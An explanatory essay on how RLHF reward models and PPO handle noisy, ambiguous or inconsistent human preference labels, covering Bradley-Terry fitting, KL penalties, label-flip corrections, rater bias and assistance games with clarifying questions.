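# Can agents trained by PPO on a learned preference model cope with ambiguous, partial or inconsistent feedback?

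## How the training works and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT made famous, trains an AI system toward a goal that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula. People look at pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. A neural network called the reward model, or preference model, learns to predict those picks and gives every output a single score. The agent is another network, the policy, which gives a probability to each action it could take or, in a chatbot, to each response it could write. It learns by trial and error to produce outputs with high scores. The classic algorithm for this last stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the policy in small steps.

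Human raters misclick, get tired, disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, and often can't see everything that matters. It is an open question how well a PPO-trained agent copes with such feedback, and coping could mean any of three things. The agent might still learn to behave well, some part of the system might represent how uncertain the goal is, or the agent might act differently when the goal is uncertain. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others.

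### One comparison, from start to finish

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a woman planning her wedding dreads shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid of breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She also can't get her bridal party together. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. Summary B mentions only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. A covers more of the post but gets a point wrong, since the woman never quite says she doubts whether to try dresses on. B is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Of seven raters, four chose A and three chose B.

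The researchers deliberately chose a hard case, picking it from ten on which raters had split. Collecting seven votes was also unusual, because they normally collected one judgment per comparison to cover more comparisons. The dataset would normally hold a single entry for this pair, either "A is better" or "B is better", depending on which rater happened to get it.

The reward model takes a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and puts out one number, $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, researchers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

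$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, where the gap between two players' ratings determines the odds of the game.

Training then adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made come out as likely. For each comparison the penalty is

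$$\text{loss}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. This is the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. If the chosen summary had a lead of 1, the loss is 0.31; if it trailed by 1, the loss is 1.31. With all seven votes on the wedding post in the data, and nothing else, the average would bottom out where the predicted chance of A is four in seven, which means a lead of about 0.29. With a single vote for A there would be no bottom at all: the wider the gap, the lower the loss. In practice the rest of the data holds the gap in check, because the same network weights have to score every other summary as well.

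In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same loss for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. Their labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs.

This stage discards much of the information in the raters' feedback. Stiennon and colleagues had their raters mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were in each choice, but the loss doesn't include that confidence rating, or the rater's reasons or identity. The model reduces many judgments to one score per output. That score has no absolute meaning, since adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the human-written summaries.

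Now PPO takes over. The policy starts as a language model that has already learned to write summaries from human examples. It writes a summary, the reward model scores the finished text, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. The reward is the score minus a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

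$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the score penalizes moving away from $\pi_0$. At $\beta = 0.05$, a summary that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model loses about 0.12 points. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few stock outputs and to keep its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Staying close to that text guards against overoptimization, the point past which true quality falls as the reward-model score rises.

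PPO itself maximizes a clipped objective:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\cdot \mathrm{Adv},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\cdot \mathrm{Adv}\big)\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the probability of a piece of text under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The advantage, $\mathrm{Adv}$, measures how much better the text turned out than an extra network, the value function, had predicted. The constant $\varepsilon$ is small, say 0.2.

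If the text did better than predicted, raising its probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the sample has no further effect. If the text did worse than predicted, lowering its probability improves the objective until the ratio falls to 0.8. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert works through the remaining cases, in which an update has moved a probability the wrong way. Clipping doesn't limit the correction in those cases. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clipping is meant to remove the incentive for large jumps in a single update.

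The KL penalty grows with the policy's distance from the starting model, and clipping limits how far the policy can move in one update. Neither depends on how well the human data support a given score. PPO would treat a score of 2 based on a thousand unanimous judgments exactly like a score of 2 that the network produced for a kind of text nobody has rated.

Training can turn a near-tie among raters, such as the wedding-dress vote, into a strong preference in the policy. The policy that exactly maximizes score minus KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose A's score leads B's by 0.29, which matches the 4-to-3 vote, the starting model gives both summaries the same probability, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their final policies. The optimal policy then favors A over B by $(4/3)^{20}$, or about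 315 to 1. It would reproduce the raters' split only at $\beta = 1$. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the actual ratio is likely to differ.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots to move and programs to play Atari games without showing them the true score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. For each pair, they chose the better clip, called the two equally good, or said they couldn't compare them. The database stored "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left out the incomparable pairs. The reward model assigned a reward to each moment of play, and the sum over the clip went into the Bradley-Terry formula. The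 eight robot tasks took 700 human comparisons each and the seven Atari games took 5,500 each, or roughly half an hour to five hours of human time per task.

The researchers trained the robots with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, and the Atari-playing agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C). Their results are therefore evidence about learning from comparisons in general rather than PPO in particular.

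Under the plain formula, a rater comparing a superb clip with a terrible one almost never picks the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however easy the choice. So they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This keeps the predicted probability of any choice between 5% and 95%, so a single clearly wrong label can no longer produce a very large loss.

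They also trained several reward models on different random samples of the data. The system sent humans the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions of human preference differed most. The researchers called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. The policy received only the average of the models' normalized scores, so it had no access to how much they differed.

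Imperfect labels made training less effective in these experiments, though mostly by a tolerable amount. The team also ran each task with labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. In the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer labels from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest human error, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of labeling as possible reasons, but they did not separate the effects of the three.

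### What can be wrong with feedback

Label noise means recorded preferences that differ from what the rater would choose with full care and information. Some problems with feedback aren't label noise, and a remedy for one problem may not help with another.

- Random flips strike every comparison with the same probability. Think of a contractor who hits the wrong key on one pair in twenty, whatever the clips show. Such slips favor no particular kind of output, so over many comparisons they can average out.
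- Structured noise depends on what the rater is looking at. A rater with a weakness for long answers will pick the longer one even when the extra paragraph is padding. Lambert names length, formatting, flattery and the opening words of a response as common sources of bias. Collecting more labels from the same raters only confirms it.
- Ties and close calls carry little information either way. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered him two responses with almost the same content and asked for a choice. Some rating scales have an even number of steps and so rule out a tie, and even a graded answer usually enters the training as a plain win or loss.
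- Raters disagree when they care about different things. On the wedding post, one person may put accuracy first and another coverage, and neither of them has made a mistake.
- Cyclic preferences go round in a circle: a rater prefers the accurate summary to the thorough one, the thorough one to the short one, and the short one to the accurate one. No three numbers can reproduce that order. Given one vote for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit assigns all three the same score, exactly as it would for a rater who doesn't care.
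- Raters may see only part of what happened. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent that learned from people never managed to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that clips of a second or two were too confusing to judge. InstructGPT's labelers had a similar handicap. They had not written the prompts and had to guess what the user meant, with instructions to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.
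- Some signals were never meant as feedback. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, and Lambert notes that the companies use people's selections as training data. Someone who enlarges the strangest of four pictures for a laugh has, as far as the data go, cast a vote for it.

A single dataset can contain mistakes, biases and sincere minority opinions. They look alike because the dataset records each one as a preference for one output over another.

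### How often raters agree

Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Their labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the best labelers on the easiest. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who did not. The InstructGPT reward model predicted its own labelers' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as those labelers agreed with each other.

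If every pair were equally hard and raters judged independently, 73% agreement would mean that each rater sided with the majority view about 84% of the time. If all the disagreement were error, roughly one label in six would be wrong.

Disagreement between people is partly error and partly settled difference of taste. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons before judging them, their agreement rose to about 95%. Much of the original disagreement probably came from things discussion can fix, such as a missed detail or a different reading of the instructions, though some people may have just given way to their colleagues. Individuals also contradict themselves. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first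 called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The samples are small, but the direction fits the finding that close pairs produce most of the disagreement.

Stricter instructions reduce disagreement between annotators somewhat but don't eliminate it. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models in law, gave its expert annotators a written rubric, and a double-blind check on a sample of the pairs found agreement of around 80%.

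Majority votes help too. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer among three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they mostly collected more comparisons instead. Discarding the less confident labels made the reward model worse, so even those labels carried some information. Developers of these systems have known from the beginning that the labels are unreliable, and they have mostly chosen to collect more labels rather than more reliable ones.

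### Three senses of coping with uncertainty

Robust learning means the finished policy performs well despite imperfect feedback. An experimenter can test for it by corrupting some labels and measuring how much worse the policy performs. A system can pass this test without any internal representation of uncertainty.

Represented uncertainty means that the system keeps a measure of how uncertain its reward estimate is. The group of reward models in the 2017 experiments is an early example, since the spread of their predictions roughly indicates which comparisons are still uncertain given the data.

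Action under uncertainty is the trained policy's ability to hedge, ask, or hold back when the goal is unclear. For example, if a user pastes in two documents and writes "make it shorter", a policy with this ability asks which one to shorten.

None of the three guarantees another. The 2017 system represented uncertainty while it learned, but the robots it trained could only move their joints and could not ask questions. A chatbot might learn to ask clarifying questions just because raters liked them, even if its reward model had no measure of uncertainty. So good performance on noisy labels is little evidence that an agent will notice when it has misread a request.

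Researchers also distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data there is because the judgments themselves vary. Seven votes on the wedding post leave plenty of epistemic uncertainty, since the 4-to-3 result is compatible with a wider population that leans heavily toward A or one that leans toward B. Asking seven thousand people would remove nearly all of it. If four thousand of them chose A and three thousand chose B, the remaining uncertainty about what the next person will say would be aleatoric. Even then, that classification depends on what information the model has. A model given information about which raters put accuracy first might predict most of the votes.

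A developer can respond to epistemic uncertainty by collecting more labels or by keeping the policy away from outputs that nobody has judged. More labels don't help with aleatoric uncertainty, so someone has to decide whose preference counts, or the agent has to find out from the person it is serving what they prefer.

The Bradley-Terry model can represent a split among raters, since it predicts a nearly 50-50 choice when two responses have similar scores. But a small gap between scores may come from thousands of evenly divided votes, or from whatever the network happens to produce for unfamiliar text. The gap also exists only between two responses, and PPO uses the score of one response at a time. A single score of 1.3 doesn't show whether raters disagreed or whether the text was unfamiliar to the network.

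### PPO in 2026, and three views of the problem

Many early efforts after ChatGPT built on PPO, but according to Lambert, several research projects have since shown the promise of simpler algorithms in the style of REINFORCE, an older algorithm that needs no value function and so saves memory. For reasoning tasks, a popular choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each of several responses to the same prompt with their average. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, a program that verifies the result can now replace the reward model, an approach known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, writes that PPO is usually used for RLHF with a learned reward model and GRPO for verifiable rewards, although either algorithm can use either kind of reward. In the introduction to the online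 RLHF Book, Lambert describes RLHF as of 2026 as one component of a longer training process, the one responsible for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

Learned reward models are thus still used mainly for tasks where no program can check the answer, which are also the tasks on which people's judgments vary most. A flaw in the reward model's scores will affect GRPO, or any other algorithm that maximizes them, as well as PPO. Findings about PPO's own components generalize less well. For instance, many reasoning set-ups now omit the KL penalty.

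There are three main views on whether PPO agents can cope with ambiguous, partial or inconsistent feedback. The most optimistic is that errors largely cancel over many thousands of comparisons, and a policy can learn to do what people want without measuring its own uncertainty. Critics reply that the standard method ignores the quality of feedback by design, since the reward model reduces every judgment to one score and PPO maximizes that score even when the evidence behind it is weak. Others accept this criticism but think engineers can fix the method by building reward models that estimate their own uncertainty and training policies to be careful where that estimate is high.

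## The view that noise averages out

On the most optimistic view of RLHF, rater mistakes are like random recording errors in a poll. If interviewers sometimes tick the wrong box, but do so at the same rate for both candidates' voters, the candidate who is truly ahead still leads in the tally, and a larger sample makes up for the lost precision.

Much of the technical literature starts from this view. *ROPO* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable preferences, assumes random label flips because that is "the standard assumption for learning from noisy data". *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that a trend found with noiseless labels persisted when 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The fit was slightly looser, and the paper suggests this is because it takes additional samples "for the noise to average out".

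### What flips do to a preference

Suppose raters working with full care would choose A over B with probability $P$, and a slip then reverses each label with probability $e$. A recorded vote for A is either a vote for A that survived or a vote for B that a slip reversed:

$$P_{\text{obs}}=(1-e)P+e(1-P)=(1-2e)P+e$$

Subtracting one half gives $P_{\text{obs}}-\tfrac12=(1-2e)(P-\tfrac12)$. Flips multiply the majority's lead by $1-2e$, which shrinks it but can't reverse it while $e$ is below one half.

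Noise compresses large score gaps more than small ones but doesn't change the order of the scores. If careful raters would prefer A to B nine times in ten and 25% of labels are flipped, A gets 70% of the recorded votes. In the Bradley-Terry model the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from $\ln 9 = 2.20$ to $\ln(7/3) = 0.85$. For a closer pair, where careful raters would prefer A 60% of the time, A's share drops to 55% and the gap halves from 0.41 to 0.20. For a unanimous pair, the gap would have no upper limit under clean labels, but with this noise it cannot exceed $\ln 3$, or 1.10.

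Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, observed this compression in real reward models. As they flipped more labels in four public datasets, the predicted probabilities clustered around 50%, while accuracy largely held until they had flipped 30 to 40% of the labels. They attributed this to noise "introducing more uncertainty in reward model predictions rather than prediction reversal".

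Some more realistic errors are just as harmless. People mislabel close pairs more often than obvious ones, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this with raters whose chance of labeling a pair correctly is a logistic function of the true score gap. That function is the Bradley-Terry model itself, so these labels fit the model perfectly, with every gap multiplied by the same constant.

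Raters may also favor whichever response is on the left of the screen. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that lopsided errors like these are equivalent to symmetric flips, because swapping the two responses also swaps the correct answer. If raters get 10% of pairs wrong when the better response is on the left and 30% when it is on the right, random placement gives a symmetric flip rate of 20%.

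### The price in labels

At a flip rate of 25%, A's lead over the halfway mark drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The random error in an average of $n$ labels shrinks with the square root of $n$, so detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many labels. For a flip rate of $e$, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 1.6 at 10% flips, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%. The 2017 Atari experiments used 5,500 comparisons per game, so a factor of four would mean 22,000.

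The rule is most accurate for close pairs. For a 9-to-1 pair, the usual formula for the error of a proportion gives a factor of about nine, but a preference that strong takes few labels to detect.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derived the same factor for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model or PPO, but aims at the same KL-penalized optimum. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) found that the amount of data needed grows at least this fast when the preferred and rejected cases lie close together in the model's internal representation.

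Im and Li's result for well-separated data is the best theoretical support for the view that noise averages out. The trained model's error rate on new comparisons stays near zero as long as the flip rate is below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples. With enough well-separated data, training would tolerate a flip rate of 40%. The proof covers DPO and similar methods that learn from a fixed dataset, but they leave open whether it extends to online reinforcement learning, which includes PPO.

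### From scores to the policy

The optimal policy weights each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a smaller reward gap lowers the odds of the preferred response. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and $\beta$ is 0.5. With clean labels, the gap of 2.20 gives odds of $9^2$, or 81 to 1, in favor of A. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the gap of 0.85 gives $(7/3)^2$, or about 5.4 to 1. The policy therefore writes B about once in 80 attempts with clean labels and about once in six with the flipped ones.

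Noisy labels therefore keep the policy closer to its starting point, which is an unintended form of caution. The reward model contains no estimate of how careless the raters were, but their carelessness flattens its scores, making the KL penalty larger relative to the differences between scores.

This caution holds the policy back from good changes as well as bad ones. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which training leveled off at a much lower reward when the reward shrank and the KL penalty did not. The effect also depends on $\beta$. At the value of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the clean odds would be $9^{20}$ to 1 and the noisy odds about 23 million to 1, so either policy would almost never produce B.

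### What happens when developers rescale the rewards

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying the reward by a constant $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. Scaling the flattened scores back up therefore weakens the penalty and removes the caution.

Developers routinely rescale rewards. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code for RLHF subtracts the mean score of a calibration dataset, divides by the standard deviation, and then subtracts the KL penalty. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, describes a similar step, called whitening, meant partly to "balance properly with the KL penalty term". Christiano and colleagues had already given their rewards a constant standard deviation in 2017. Stiennon and colleagues only shifted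 the zero point, which doesn't change the gaps between scores.

With only two equally likely responses, the standard deviation is half the gap, so dividing by it makes the new gap exactly 2, whether the old one was 2.20 or 0.85. At $\beta = 0.5$ the odds are $\exp(4)$, about 55 to 1, in both cases, so the noise no longer affects the policy.

When some prompts have lopsided preferences and others have close ones, noisy labels can make the policy more decided on close calls than it would be with perfect raters. Suppose half the prompts have a 9-to-1 pair and half a 6-to-4 pair, with each pair's scores centered on zero and all scores divided by the overall standard deviation. With clean labels, the optimal odds are about 261 to 1 on the lopsided pairs and 2.8 to 1 on the close ones. With 25% of labels flipped, they are 246 to 1 and 3.7 to 1. Noise compresses the large gaps most, so rescaling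 overcompensates on the small ones.

Rescaling also can't restore the lost precision. A reward model fitted to noisy labels has larger random errors relative to the true differences between responses, and dividing the rewards by their standard deviation magnifies both.

Whether the caution survives depends on how the code rescales rewards. It survives if a developer rescales after subtracting the KL penalty, because both terms then shrink or grow together. GRPO normalizes rewards within each prompt's group of responses, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes that division as changing the effective temperature, which is the role of $\beta$ here. With two responses per group, an overwhelming preference and a near-tie would both end up with a gap of 2. Accidental caution is therefore a weak reason for optimism about PPO as people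 commonly run it.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known, the training loss can take it into account, and the reward model can recover the original gap. The allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for a 10% chance of a random answer does this. A random answer is wrong half the time, so the allowance amounts to a flip rate of 5%, and the predicted chance of a vote for A becomes

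$$P_{\text{pred}}(A\succ B)=0.9\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)+0.05$$

If raters choose A 86% of the time, the best fit is $\sigma = 0.9$, which restores the 9-to-1 preference. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derived a loss of the same form for any flip rate below one half. They also point out that the plain loss adjusts the model most on the pairs it ranks most confidently against the label, and these pairs often include wrong labels. With the corrected loss, the adjustment from such pairs shrinks to zero.

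Ray Chowdhury and colleagues took another route. Write $L$ for the ordinary loss on the label as recorded and $L'$ for the loss on the same label reversed. Their debiased loss is

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-e)\,L-e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

At $e = 0.25$ this is $1.5L - 0.5L'$. Three labels in four are right and contribute that amount, while the fourth contributes the same expression with $L$ and $L'$ swapped, so the average is exactly the loss that clean labels would have given. The drawback is that a wrong label now pulls harder in the wrong direction than before, and the method relies on the right labels to outweigh it.

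The smoothed or "conservative" loss, $(1-e)L+eL'$, looks similar but has a plus sign where the debiased loss has a minus. It keeps the model from becoming too sure of any one label, at the price of compressing the gap a second time. For the 9-to-1 pair with 25% flips, unlimited labels and $\beta = 0.5$, the losses give these results:

| Training loss | Fitted chance of A | Score gap | Policy odds for A |
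|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, clean labels | 0.90 | 2.20 | 81 |
| Plain loss, flipped labels | 0.70 | 0.85 | 5.4 |
| Smoothed loss, $e = 0.25$ | 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.3 |
| 10% random-answer allowance | 0.72 | 0.96 | 6.8 |
| Corrected or debiased loss, $e = 0.25$ | 0.90 | 2.20 | 81 |

Results from finite training fit the theory less neatly. When Ray Chowdhury and colleagues ran PPO on a movie-review task with 40% of labels flipped, the debiased loss did best, as the theory predicts, but smoothing also beat the plain loss. Smoothing probably helped because, with few labels per pair, reducing overfitting matters more than estimating the gap accurately.

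### Where the argument breaks down

The corrections depend on the true rate of flipped labels, which nobody knows. If response A gets 70% of the votes, the true preference might be 9 to 1 with 25% of the labels flipped, or 7 to 3 with none flipped. Wang and colleagues call the true rate "unobservable in practice" and treat it as a setting to tune, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues would choose it by cross-validation. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) identifies a related ambiguity in the DPO loss, which depends only on the ratio of the KL coefficient to the scale of annotator noise. Researchers therefore can't estimate the two separately from the data without first fixing the scale of the reward. Even someone who knew the exact flip rate wouldn't know which labels are wrong. In tests reported in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026),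 correcting DPO for a known flip rate recovered only part of the lost performance.

Wang and colleagues argue that a developer can safely overestimate the flip rate, since their loss still reaches the right optimum when the data are cleaner than assumed. This guarantee assumes that, without noise, the better response would win every time. If people are truly divided, an overestimate exaggerates the majority's preference. With an assumed flip rate of 25%, the loss can explain at most 75% of votes going to A, so a real 9-to-1 preference with no flips would push the score gap up without limit. The 4-to-3 vote on the wedding-dress summaries would become 9 to 5, doubling the gap. The correction cannot distinguish a minority opinion from a mistake, which matters a great deal when labels from many people are pooled.

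Flipped labels may not fit any set of scores. Suppose careful raters prefer A to B by 9 to 1 and B to C by 9 to 1, which in the Bradley-Terry model implies that they prefer A to C by 81 to 1. If 25% of the labels are then flipped, the log-odds for each of the first two pairs are 0.85. The log-odds for A over C should therefore be 1.69, but in the recorded votes they are 1.07. A reward model trained equally on all three pairs learns score gaps of about 0.65 between neighbors and 1.30 between A and C. The ranking is still correct in this example, but the score gaps can no longer be read simply as log-odds, and more labels won't remove the conflict.

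The most serious problem is structured noise. The derivation requires a flip rate below one half for every type of pair, not just on average. For example, the better response might be short and the worse one long and padded in a fifth of the pairs. If raters who like length flip 60% of the labels on those pairs and 10% on the rest, the overall flip rate is only 20%. But where careful raters would choose the short response 90% of the time, it now gets only 42% of the votes, and the reward model learns to prefer padding.

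*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore replaces the single flip rate with one that varies from comparison to comparison. Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold for varying rates too, with the average in place of $e$. That is plausible if the errors are unrelated to the content of the responses, but in the example of the padded answers they depend on it. Wang and colleagues can also accommodate varying rates, provided every rate is below one half. The raters who prefer longer answers violate that condition on one pair in five, and no statistic computed from their labels alone would reveal it.

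## The view that the method cannot reason about what people want

Some critics of RLHF would object to the order of its two stages even if the labels were perfect. By the time the policy trains on the reward model's scores, the goal is fixed, and the policy gains nothing from finding out more about it.

Training the reward model before the policy was a deliberate choice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for the method, separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. This separation lets engineers test a reward model on fresh comparisons before any policy trains on it, and use the same reward model with PPO or another algorithm.

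Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), described the same design on the podcast TalkRL as two modules, one for figuring out what people want and one for trying to do it. His paper argues for a single policy that does both, because such a policy can choose an action partly for what it will reveal. Alternating between reward learning and policy training doesn't give an agent that ability. In the 2017 experiments, people kept labeling clips while the agent trained, but a separate rule chose which clips to show them, and the agent received no reward for producing an informative one.

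### A game with a hidden goal

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed an alternative that researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$. The state of the world is $s$, the human's and robot's actions are $a_H$ and $a_R$, and $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and can watch what the human does.

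After each human action, the robot can update its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)\;\propto\; b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta)$$

The update multiplies each goal's probability by the chance that someone with that goal would have acted as this person did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the person and the robot can act optimally using strategies that depend only on the state of the world and the robot's belief about the goal. An ideal assistant therefore represents its uncertainty about the goal and acts on it, but PPO's objective doesn't include a belief about the goal.

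Because both players receive the same reward, they both benefit when the human reveals $\theta$ to the robot. In one of the paper's examples, they make paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. At the start, every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

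Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot can infer only that $\theta$ is below one half, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that accounts for the human's strategy infers that $\theta$ is near the middle and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples and far outweighs the 0.02 the human gave up.

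A standard reward model cannot account for this kind of teaching, because its training assumes that every choice shows which output the rater likes better. If a rater chose the worse output to make a point, the model would wrongly count that choice as a preference for it.

The robot also needs an assumption about how reliable its teacher is. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, and it performed best at intermediate levels. A robot that assumed random behavior learned nothing from a demonstration. When it assumed perfect behavior, many different goals would have led to the same route, so it couldn't tell which goal the human had.

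### When asking pays

Take the user who pastes in two documents and writes "make it shorter". Say there is a 60% chance that the user means the first document. Shortening the right one is worth 10 points, shortening the wrong one costs 10, and asking costs 1 in time and annoyance. An immediate guess is worth

$$0.6\times 10+0.4\times(-10)=2$$

while a question followed by the right action is worth $10-1=9$.

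More generally, if the likelier document has probability $p$, a guess is worth $20p-10$, so asking is better whenever $p$ is below 95%. If the user's answer is wrong with probability $q$, asking is worth $9-20q$, which is still better than guessing as long as $q$ is below 35%. With one answer in six wrong, for example, asking would be worth about 5.7.

A two-stage system could instead use the average over the two goals as its reward. Shortening the first document scores 2 and shortening the second scores −2, so PPO learns to shorten the first. This is sensible given the information available, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once the robot can learn nothing more about the goal, its best policy is to maximize the average reward. The two-stage system earns 7 points less than the one that asks because it stops learning about the goal while the user is still there to answer.

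*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's 2021 doctoral thesis, develops the same idea into an argument that a system has an incentive to seek human supervision when it is uncertain how much its actions are worth. The incentive weakens as the uncertainty falls. In the thesis's example, an assistant that is more than 95% sure does better to act than to seek supervision.

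In chatbot training, the reward model often scores a single response, so it scores a clarifying question before anyone has answered it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that training for highly rated single responses discourages an assistant from asking for clarification or hedging.

### How raters can reward a question

Defenders of RLHF can reply that raters can prefer a question to a guess, provided the outputs they compare include questions. A reward model can learn to score "Which document do you mean?" high after a vague request and low after a clear one, and PPO would then train the policy to ask when a request is unclear. The policy would learn the result of the raters' reasoning about uncertainty.

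*ADAPT* (2025) reports something similar for household tasks, where a language model plays the user and the agent can ask questions such as "How would you like your eggs cooked?" After training with Reflection-DPO, the agent asked informative questions and satisfied the user's preferences at a rate 8.6% higher than the untrained model. Reflection-DPO isn't PPO, but the argument here is about what the training rewards, so it doesn't depend on the algorithm.

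Whether raters would reward the question depends on what they know. Suppose ten raters compare the question with a shortened version of the first document. Six of them have that document in mind, and the other four have the second. If the assistant asked, the six would each lose 1 point and the four would each gain 19. Asking is far better on average, but the vote goes 6 to 4 for guessing because a comparison records which output a rater prefers, not by how much.

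Raters who don't know what the user meant can better judge a clarifying question, because they face the same uncertainty as the assistant. They can see that a question is worth 9 and a guess only 2. InstructGPT's labelers often didn't know what the user meant, but they were instructed to skip the least clear prompts, which probably removed some of the cases where a question was the best response.

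### What assistance games require

Assistance games have weaknesses too. To infer a person's goal by Bayes' rule, the robot needs a model of how likely a person with a given goal is to act in a given way. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a distinctive feature of these games is that changes in the robot's belief depend on the human's entire policy as well as the observed action. If its model of the human is wrong, the robot draws the wrong conclusion from accurate observations. In one case in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the human's actions serve purely as a code. The human and robot can learn as well as possible if they share the code, but can do arbitrarily badly otherwise.

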